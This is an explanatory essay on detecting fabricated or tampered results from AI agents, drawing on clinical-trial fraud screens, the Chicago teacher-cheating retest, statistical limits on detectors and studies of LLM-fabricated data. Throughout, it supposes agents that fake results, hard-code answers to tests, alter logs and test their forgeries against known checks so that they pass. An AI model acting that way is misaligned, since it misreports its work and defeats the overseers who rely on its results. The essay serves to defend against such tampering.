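Effect size is an attractive check for AI results because it requires little information. The developer can compare an agent's reported improvement with the improvements in similar work that she watched. Published papers are a poorer standard because journals prefer striking results, so published effects tend to be too large. However, a real breakthrough may fail the check, and a forger can evade it by claiming a smaller improvement. In the anchoring experiment, the check was less effective at detecting data fabricated by the 11 psychologists who had used random number generators (average AUROC 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the others), although the Stroop experiment showed no such difference.

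More than half of the datasets in each experiment were invented. If only 2% had been, a test that caught all of them and had a false-alarm rate of 5% would still be right about only 29% of the datasets it flagged. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore argue against widespread use of these tests, especially automated use.

### The dispute over spine trials

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when a test finds little. After others had questioned a group of back-pain trials, Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, looked for similar problems in 167 trials from four spine journals. They used only counts, such as the number of smokers in each group, because rounded averages can make groups look too similar. They calculated a p-value for each variable and combined them for each trial, much as Carlisle had.

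About two trials should have had a combined p-value above 0.99 by chance, but five did. Levayer and colleagues found possible explanations for three of them. One had only 15 patients in each group, which distorts the test. Another had assigned patients in balanced blocks within each country. The third came from the research group whose work had prompted the survey. Without these three, the excess was no longer significant. Levayer and colleagues called the results reassuring and concluded that readers could generally assume, with some caution, that trials in these journals were genuine.

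Setting aside the third trial is odd, because if its data are false, the test was right to flag it.

Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025), in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, reanalysed the same dataset and were less reassured. They could not reproduce 172 of the 522 p-values reported in the original papers (a third) with any of the usual tests. For 5.5% of the variables, the counts did not add up to the number of patients. Groups also differed by just one or two patients 20–25% more often than expected. Bolland and colleagues relied on the spreadsheet that Levayer and colleagues published, so some of these errors may be mistakes in copying figures from the papers.

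Bolland and colleagues also objected to the method. Of the 167 trials, 98 had five or fewer p-values, which is probably too few for a reliable conclusion. The combined p-value also reveals only an excess of values near 0 or near 1. Ten independent p-values would all fall between 0.45 and 0.55 about once in 10 billion trials, but their combined p-value would be close to 0.5, which looks ordinary.

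Their most important objection is that published data can show errors, impossible figures or improbable patterns, but only an investigation can establish how these arose. They therefore think it unwise to infer either the presence or the absence of fraud from the data alone. They cite a comparison that found discrepancies in 42 of 50 retracted trials (84%) and in 24 of 50 trials that had not been retracted (48%), a likelihood ratio of only 1.75. If 5% of trials deserve retraction, finding a discrepancy in a trial raises the probability that it deserves retraction to only about 8%.

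The critics are right about the cause, but the 2023 survey is still evidence against widespread copying. If forgers had produced many of these trials by copying figures from one group to the other, the test should have flagged far more than five. It could easily have missed rarer fabrication, though. If eight of the trials (5%) had invented baseline tables and the test caught a quarter of them, that would add only two flags, too few to distinguish from chance.

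### Turning many checks into one judgement

An investigator who has run 20 or 30 checks needs a way to combine the results. Counting failures would give an addition error the same weight as an experiment that never happened.

In *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues started with 120 checks from earlier work and, with 13 advisers, developed a tool with 31. Reviewers look for repeated patterns, missing correlations, suspicious sequences in the allocation of patients, and mismatches between the participant data and the published paper. They rate each item as having no issues, some or minor issues, or many or major issues. They then consider the ratings together and take their questions to the people who ran the trial.

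In a pilot on trials in newborn babies, the tool raised at least one possible issue in 57 of the 73 trials with row-level data (78%). Most of the issues were minor problems or honest errors, which the investigators helped to resolve. Hunter and colleagues excluded only three of the 73 trials. One reason for exclusion was that variables known to be highly correlated showed no association.

In a separate test, a reviewer who did not know which datasets were suspect identified all five with known problems and accepted the other eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A tool that catches only 55% of bad datasets would still catch all five about 5% of the time. The five bad datasets also came from journal editors, so someone had already detected them.

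INSPECT-SR has 21 checks, none of which needs patient records. They cover four areas: retractions and other warnings, the conduct of the trial, copied text or figures, and the results. The reviewer rates each area as having no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst area rating, and some concerns in several areas can add up to serious concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for how many failed checks make a trial untrustworthy. A retraction is usually enough on its own, and the reviewer can then stop.

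They recommend that two people assess each trial separately, compare their ratings and ask its authors about anything unclear. Reviewers should exclude trials with serious concerns. If a trial has only some concerns, they should calculate their results with and without it.

Using the worst rating prevents 20 passes from hiding one decisive failure, which can happen when software averages hundreds of p-values. AI developers should treat an experiment with no matching run on the server as a serious concern, even if its numbers look ordinary. They should not be seriously concerned about a number just because Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program did not certify it, since most such numbers had a proper source.

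These tools still depend on the people who use them. In *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024) consulted 71 people with experience of assessing suspect studies, and many were unfamiliar with the statistical checks. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (2025), assessors applied an earlier, longer list of checks to 95 trials and had concerns about roughly one in three. They found many of the checks difficult and thought they might have been too sceptical in some cases.

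It is also unclear how to measure the accuracy of such a tool. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions as the correct answers, because the decision to retract a paper is partly arbitrary. AI developers have an advantage here because they can deliberately produce runs with and without tampering, and so know which are which.

### Can AI do the checking?

An AI could run all these checks much faster than a person. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how often agents noticed false data without being told to look for it. For each of five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, they took a real dataset and made a "poisoned" version by adding false records and a misleading description. They put each poisoned version in a private repository that the agents could not distinguish from a public one, then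 asked the agents to research the topic. The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The agents retrieved the poisoned data in 84% of 450 runs but flagged it in only 6%. In half of the runs, the final report presented the false finding without warning. When agents found both the real and fake datasets, they sometimes questioned the real one and accepted the fake. Asking for a more critical analysis did not improve detection.

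Specific instructions did. Gyevnár and colleagues ran another 450 trials, divided equally between the simplest original prompt and two defences:

| Instructions | Runs that flagged the poisoned data | Runs that presented the false finding without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Act as a rigorous, critical scientist | 31% | 17% |
| The same, plus a five-part audit of the data | 77% | 0% |

The audit required the agent to look for papers that used the dataset, signs of its reputation (such as downloads), statistical anomalies, and conflicts with related datasets. The instructions also included a warning that someone might have poisoned the data. The best predictors of a high-risk rating were conflicts with related datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values or a suspiciously even distribution. The agents could evidently test for these problems but seldom did so without being told.

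These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may be more alert. But a detection rate of 77% means little without the false-alarm rate, and a warning about poisoning could lead an agent to flag honest data too. If 5% of all datasets were poisoned and the audit also flagged 20% of honest ones, only about 17% of the datasets it flagged would be poisoned. A developer should therefore test any AI checker on honest data as well. A checker built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same problems.

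### Responding to a flag

Since many flags are false alarms, the developer should begin with cheap steps and continue only if they leave the question open:

1. Check the flag itself. She confirms the number of runs and what the figures measure, and finds out how often the same test flags honest work of that kind.
2. Ask for the records and an explanation. She should first save a copy of the logs, in case the agent can alter them. The request should be neutral, because most problems in the newborn trials had innocent explanations.
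3. Run a second test on different evidence, such as tracing the reported numbers to their runs. She chooses the test and its threshold before she sees the outcome.
4. Treat the result as provisional. If a decision would be the same without it, she can go ahead. Otherwise, the decision should wait.
5. Measure the outcome again, with tools the agent can't reach.

Suppose tracing a result takes one hour and measuring it again takes 20. In the opening example, measuring all 83 flagged results again would take about 1,650 hours. If the developer traces them first and measures only the 27 that fail both tests, she needs about 620 hours, but she misses 10 or 11 of the 35 tampered results that the first test flagged. Missing those may be acceptable for routine work. If a result is used to decide whether a model is safe to release, she should measure it again without tracing it first.

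She should also remeasure some of the unflagged results, because she would otherwise have no sign that the test had missed any tampering. Fifteen of the 50 tampered results passed the first test, about 1.6% of everything that passed, so a random sample of 100 unflagged results would contain one or two of them on average.

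## When the fabricator knows the tests: limits and fresh measurements

An agent that has read about fabricated data can run the usual tests on its own numbers before it reports them, and change whatever fails. The more closely its fabricated data resemble honest data, the more it can hide this way, and the less any test of the data can detect.

### The limit on every test

Suppose an agent reports on small batches of training runs, and the developer sees only how many runs in each batch crashed.

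| Crashed runs in a batch | Honest data | Fabricated data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| One | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Two | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. An event can be any set of possible records, such as "no crashes" or "at least one crash". The largest gap in this example is 10 points, so the distance is 0.10. Adding up the absolute differences in each record's probability and halving the total gives the same answer. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

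The records that a test flags also form an event. The detection rate is the probability of that event for fabricated data and the false-alarm rate is its probability for honest data, so the two rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses this inequality to study software that looks for AI-written essays:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

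At a distance of 0.10, a test with 5% false alarms catches at most 15% of fabricated data, and it may catch much less. For example, the best such test on the crash counts of a single batch flags a random 10% of the batches with no crashes, and it catches only 6% of fabricated batches.

When the distance between honest and tampered results is zero, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the test is no better than flagging results at random. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) proves that no detector can then be right more often than always guessing the more common kind. If 5% of results involve tampering, calling every result honest is right 95% of the time but finds no tampering.

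The limit also applies to AI judges, secret tests and combinations of tests, because they all use the same data. Secret tests can still help in practice, because a forger who knows the published tests will correct the features they measure but may leave others wrong. The distance between forged and genuine data can therefore be large even when the forged data pass every published test.

Nobody knows the distance between honest data and the data that current agents would fabricate. Garland notes that a classifier can put a lower bound on it. If a classifier correctly labels 60% of an equal mixture of honest and fabricated data, the distance is at least 0.2. But if a classifier does no better than guessing, the distance could still be large, since a better classifier might succeed.

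### When more data help

The developer can do much better with many batches. In 100 independent batches, an honest agent would report about 50 crash-free batches and the fabricator about 60. If she flags any agent that reports 59 or more crash-free batches, the false-alarm rate is about 4% and the detection rate about 62%. With 400 batches and a threshold of 217, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate 99%.

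The number of records an auditor needs grows with the inverse square of the distance between the honest and fabricated distributions, so if the fabricator halves that distance, she needs about four times as many. As long as some difference remains in each record, the distance between the full datasets approaches 1 as they grow, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). But if the fabricator reproduces the honest distribution exactly, including any relations between batches, collecting more batches doesn't help her. An agent can do this without any statistical skill by copying old honest runs.

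Variety in the honest data makes detection harder. Garland's detector has to classify an essay without information about how that student normally writes, and some students write much as an AI does. Suppose 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05 of AI writing. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays, which is 7.5% of all honest essays. Garland's figures are illustrative, but a developer faces the same problem when she applies one test to many kinds of task. If honest results on an unusual task resemble fabricated ones, she has to accept false alarms on that task or miss most of the tampering.

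Garland recommends collecting richer evidence than the essay, such as drafts or an oral examination. For an agent, the equivalent is a log it couldn't edit.

### How well language models fabricate data

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, measured how much a deliberate attempt to avoid detection helps. They had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments, and found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 tests (34%). They then had a customised version of the model produce 12 refined datasets, and found signs in 14 of 304 tests (5%). Four of the refined datasets passed as authentic.

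If each of those tests had a 5% false-alarm rate, genuine data would have failed about 15 of the 304. By that standard, the total number of failures no longer indicated fabrication. Eight datasets still had suspicious features, and the other four passed these tests but might have failed others.

GPT-4o is old by late 2026, but there is less evidence on newer models, and it comes mostly from researchers who want synthetic data for legitimate uses. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models averages, standard deviations and ranges, but no correlations, from 1,000 real patients with hip fractures and asked each model to invent 1,000 more patients.

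Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages almost perfectly, but the relations between variables less accurately. Among the real patients, the amount of rehabilitation correlated with the length of stay at 0.73. The correlation was 0.84 in Gemini's data, 0.41 in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.02 in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With 1,000 patients in each group, even Gemini's figure differs from the real one by about six standard errors, so someone with the real records could easily have told the datasets apart.

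GPT-4o had a similar weakness. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's invented surgical patients matched real ones on 12 of 13 variables, one of which was just the case number. The exception was body mass index, which the model had calculated from each patient's height and weight. Average height and weight both matched, so the model probably hadn't made its taller patients heavy enough.

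Fabricated measurements can also obey a physical law too exactly. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon*, compared measurements of an electrical circuit with data from programs that a language model had written. Real voltage and current readings have separate errors, so the resistance calculated from them was typically off by about 0.006 ohms. In the fabricated data the discrepancy was smaller than a quadrillionth of an ohm, which is rounding error. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't produce valid data for truly new experiments. A single circuit is far too little evidence for that conclusion, and a forger who knew about this test could avoid the mistake.

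The researchers who tested newer models didn't ask them to evade detection. Momosaki and colleagues also allowed each model only one attempt, and none of their three models was its developer's strongest by late 2026. The results show that newer models still leave traces when they work from summaries alone, but not how well a stronger model would do if it had honest records to imitate and could test its own output, as an agent in a developer's system often can. Taloni and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should expect at least some of such a model's forgeries to pass.

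### Evidence the forger can't write

If fabricated data might pass the consistency tests, the deciding evidence has to come from somewhere else. Reeves-McLaren (2026) makes this argument for materials science in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*. He cites a survey of 250 scientists in which experts distinguished real microscope images from AI-generated ones with only 40–51% accuracy. He recommends asking for the raw files that instruments save. An X-ray file from a large research facility, for example, records the beam energy, the detector's calibration and the time, which have to agree with each other and with the state of the machine that day.

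Such files are much harder to forge than a table of numbers, but they count as outside evidence only if the suspect can't write or replace them. They also can't reveal a swapped sample. The blood analysers in the stroke trial presumably saved accurate files on the mixed blood. To settle the question, someone independent has to measure the outcome again.

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

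Chicago's public schools provide an unusually good test of this approach. Pupils there took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, each year. From 1996, low reading scores could put a school on probation, which might end with the district closing it and dismissing or reassigning the staff. From 1997, pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade. School staff handled the answer sheets before sending them off, so they could alter the measurement their jobs depended on.

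Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in the test answers of pupils in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000. Their screen combined two kinds of evidence. One was an unusually large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, as expected if the first rise didn't come from learning. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a block of questions, or a class doing well on hard questions and badly on easy ones.

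Among classes with ordinary answer patterns, these two kinds of evidence were only weakly related. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, large swings in scores suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating, which let them estimate that it occurred in 4–5% of classes each year without knowing exactly which classes had cheated.

Jacob and Levitt also altered some answer sheets themselves to measure how much cheating the screen would miss. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected only 4% of cases. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, it detected just under 60%, but that fell to 34% if they scattered the corrections. A cheater who took a little care could therefore escape detection most of the time, although the screen still detected nearly all of the most extreme cases. It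 rarely flagged good teachers. When Jacob and Levitt simulated an honest improvement of six questions for half the class, the screen flagged it only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the school system, invited Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt to help choose classes for a retest. The 2003 scores didn't exist yet, so they chose classes using the 2002 gains and answer patterns. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that 117 classes took a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original. Specially trained staff from the central office ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale used here.

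| Group | Classes | Reading: gain on original exam | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain on original exam | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusations | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
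| Chosen at random from the rest | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | | |

(Some classes took only one subject.)

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading. That alone would not have proved cheating, because the staff told pupils that the retest didn't count, so they may have tried less hard. But the randomly chosen classes had the same reason to try less hard and lost only 2.3 points.

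Luck could also explain some of the fall, because a class that does exceptionally well once will usually do less well the next time. The classes with large gains but ordinary answers help to rule this out. The comparison is best in maths, where these classes had originally gained 28.8 points, nearly as much as the most suspicious classes (30.0). They lost 3.3 points on the retest, while the most suspicious classes lost 10.7.

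The results for individual classes overlapped very little between the two groups. None of the 17 comparison classes with large gains lost more than 7 points in reading, whereas over 80% of the most suspicious classes did. Some of the suspicious classes that did not may have been honest ones that the screen wrongly flagged.

The retest also showed which parts of the screen best predicted a fall in scores. The strongest predictor was getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Identical blocks of answers look far more damning but were a much weaker predictor. A developer can use a few fresh measurements to improve her consistency tests in the same way.

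After the retest, officials investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls, partly by looking for erasures on the original answer sheets. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, the school system fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. A fresh measurement deters tampering only if someone acts on the result. Chicago had already been retesting about 100 classes a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to discipline.

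### Checking a random sample

The Chicago retest concentrated on classes that already looked suspicious. This uses a limited budget well, but a cheater who knows how the screen works can stay out of that group. The retest also included four classes named in anonymous accusations. The screen would not have flagged any of them, yet their scores, like those of the suspicious classes, fell more than the scores of the randomly chosen classes. With only four classes, the difference could be chance.

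A fabricator can't prepare for checks chosen at random after the results are in. Suppose 5% of an agent's results involve tampering, and someone independent measures the outcome again for a random sample. The chance that 59 checks all land on honest results is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered result. If only 1% of results involve tampering, the same chance requires 299 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of tampered results, and it hardly depends on whether the agent produced a thousand results or a million.

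The developer has to draw the sample after the agent has submitted its results, using random numbers that the agent can't predict. She also has to include long tasks, because if she checks only those that take less than an hour, the agent can safely tamper with the rest. Whoever does the measuring should not know what the agent reported, because people tend to recheck a surprising number and accept an expected one.

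The figure of 59 also assumes that the check is accurate. If it recognises only 80% of tampered results, she needs 74 checks. If it wrongly fails 1% of honest results, 59 checks of a completely honest agent will produce at least one failure about 45% of the time. If the same cause corrupts both the original measurement and the new one, running more checks won't help.

Many outcomes vary by chance, so a fresh measurement rarely gives exactly the same number. The developer can account for this as Chicago did, by also remeasuring results she has good reason to trust. If the scores of models she trained herself drop by half a point on new test questions and the agent's drop by four, the new questions alone probably don't explain the agent's larger drop.

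Random checks are good at revealing that tampering exists but poor at finding all of it. If 50 of 1,000 results involve tampering, 59 checks will find about three and miss the other 47. Three failures in 59 are also compatible with a true tampering rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. At 20 hours per measurement, the checks would take 1,180 hours, but she would learn whether she can rely on the agent's unchecked results. No test of the reported data can establish that if the forgeries are good enough.

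### Which AI outcomes can someone measure again?

| Outcome | Fresh measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A program works | Run new tests on a clean machine | Tests cover only part of what the program should do |
| A trained model is accurate | Score the saved model on new data | Someone has to collect and label the data |
| A training method is better than another | Repeat the training from new starting points | Large models cost a lot to train |
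| A new material has a certain property | Have another laboratory make and test it | It is slow, and people seldom do it |
| Users found an assistant helpful | Ask a random sample of them directly | They forget, or change their minds |
| An agent did no damage last week | Examine records that it couldn't alter | Nobody can repeat the week |
| A plan will be safe for ten years | Wait | The decision comes first |

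Programs are among the easiest outcomes to check, but the developer should use new tests instead of repeating the old ones. If an agent has written a program that recognises the original test inputs and returns the expected answers, the program will pass those tests again on any machine. Chicago similarly used a different version of the exam because pupils might have remembered answers that a teacher had given them.

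Scientific results can often be measured again, but few people do it. Reeves-McLaren reports that 5–11 years after publication, no one had independently remade 89% of metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. The journal *Organic Syntheses* has every procedure repeated before it publishes, and from 2010 to 2016 it rejected 7.5% of submissions because the procedure could not be reproduced. Most of those failures were probably not fraud, but readers of a journal without this rule would have had no warning of them.

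Greenbaum (2026) argues in *Scientific slop* that checking gets harder as AI takes on more of the research. Scientists can compare a protein structure predicted by the AI system AlphaFold with one determined by experiment. Checking whether an AI chose the right hypothesis to test is much harder, because the answer depends partly on what the experiments it didn't propose would have found.

Measuring an old result again is also different from watching the agent do new work. The Chicago pupils couldn't pretend to know more than they did, so a supervised exam showed what their original scores should have been. But an agent may be able to do a task honestly and still tamper when nobody is looking. Good performance under supervision is therefore weak evidence about its earlier results, and the developer still needs to check the programs or models it submitted.

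If an outcome can't be measured again later, the independent measurement has to be made the first time. A developer can have a separate machine record everything an agent sends over the network, or save a copy of a database before the agent changes it. A laboratory can divide each sample and lock half of it away before an AI-controlled instrument analyses the rest. An investigator can then choose at random which recordings and samples to examine, and storing the others usually costs little.
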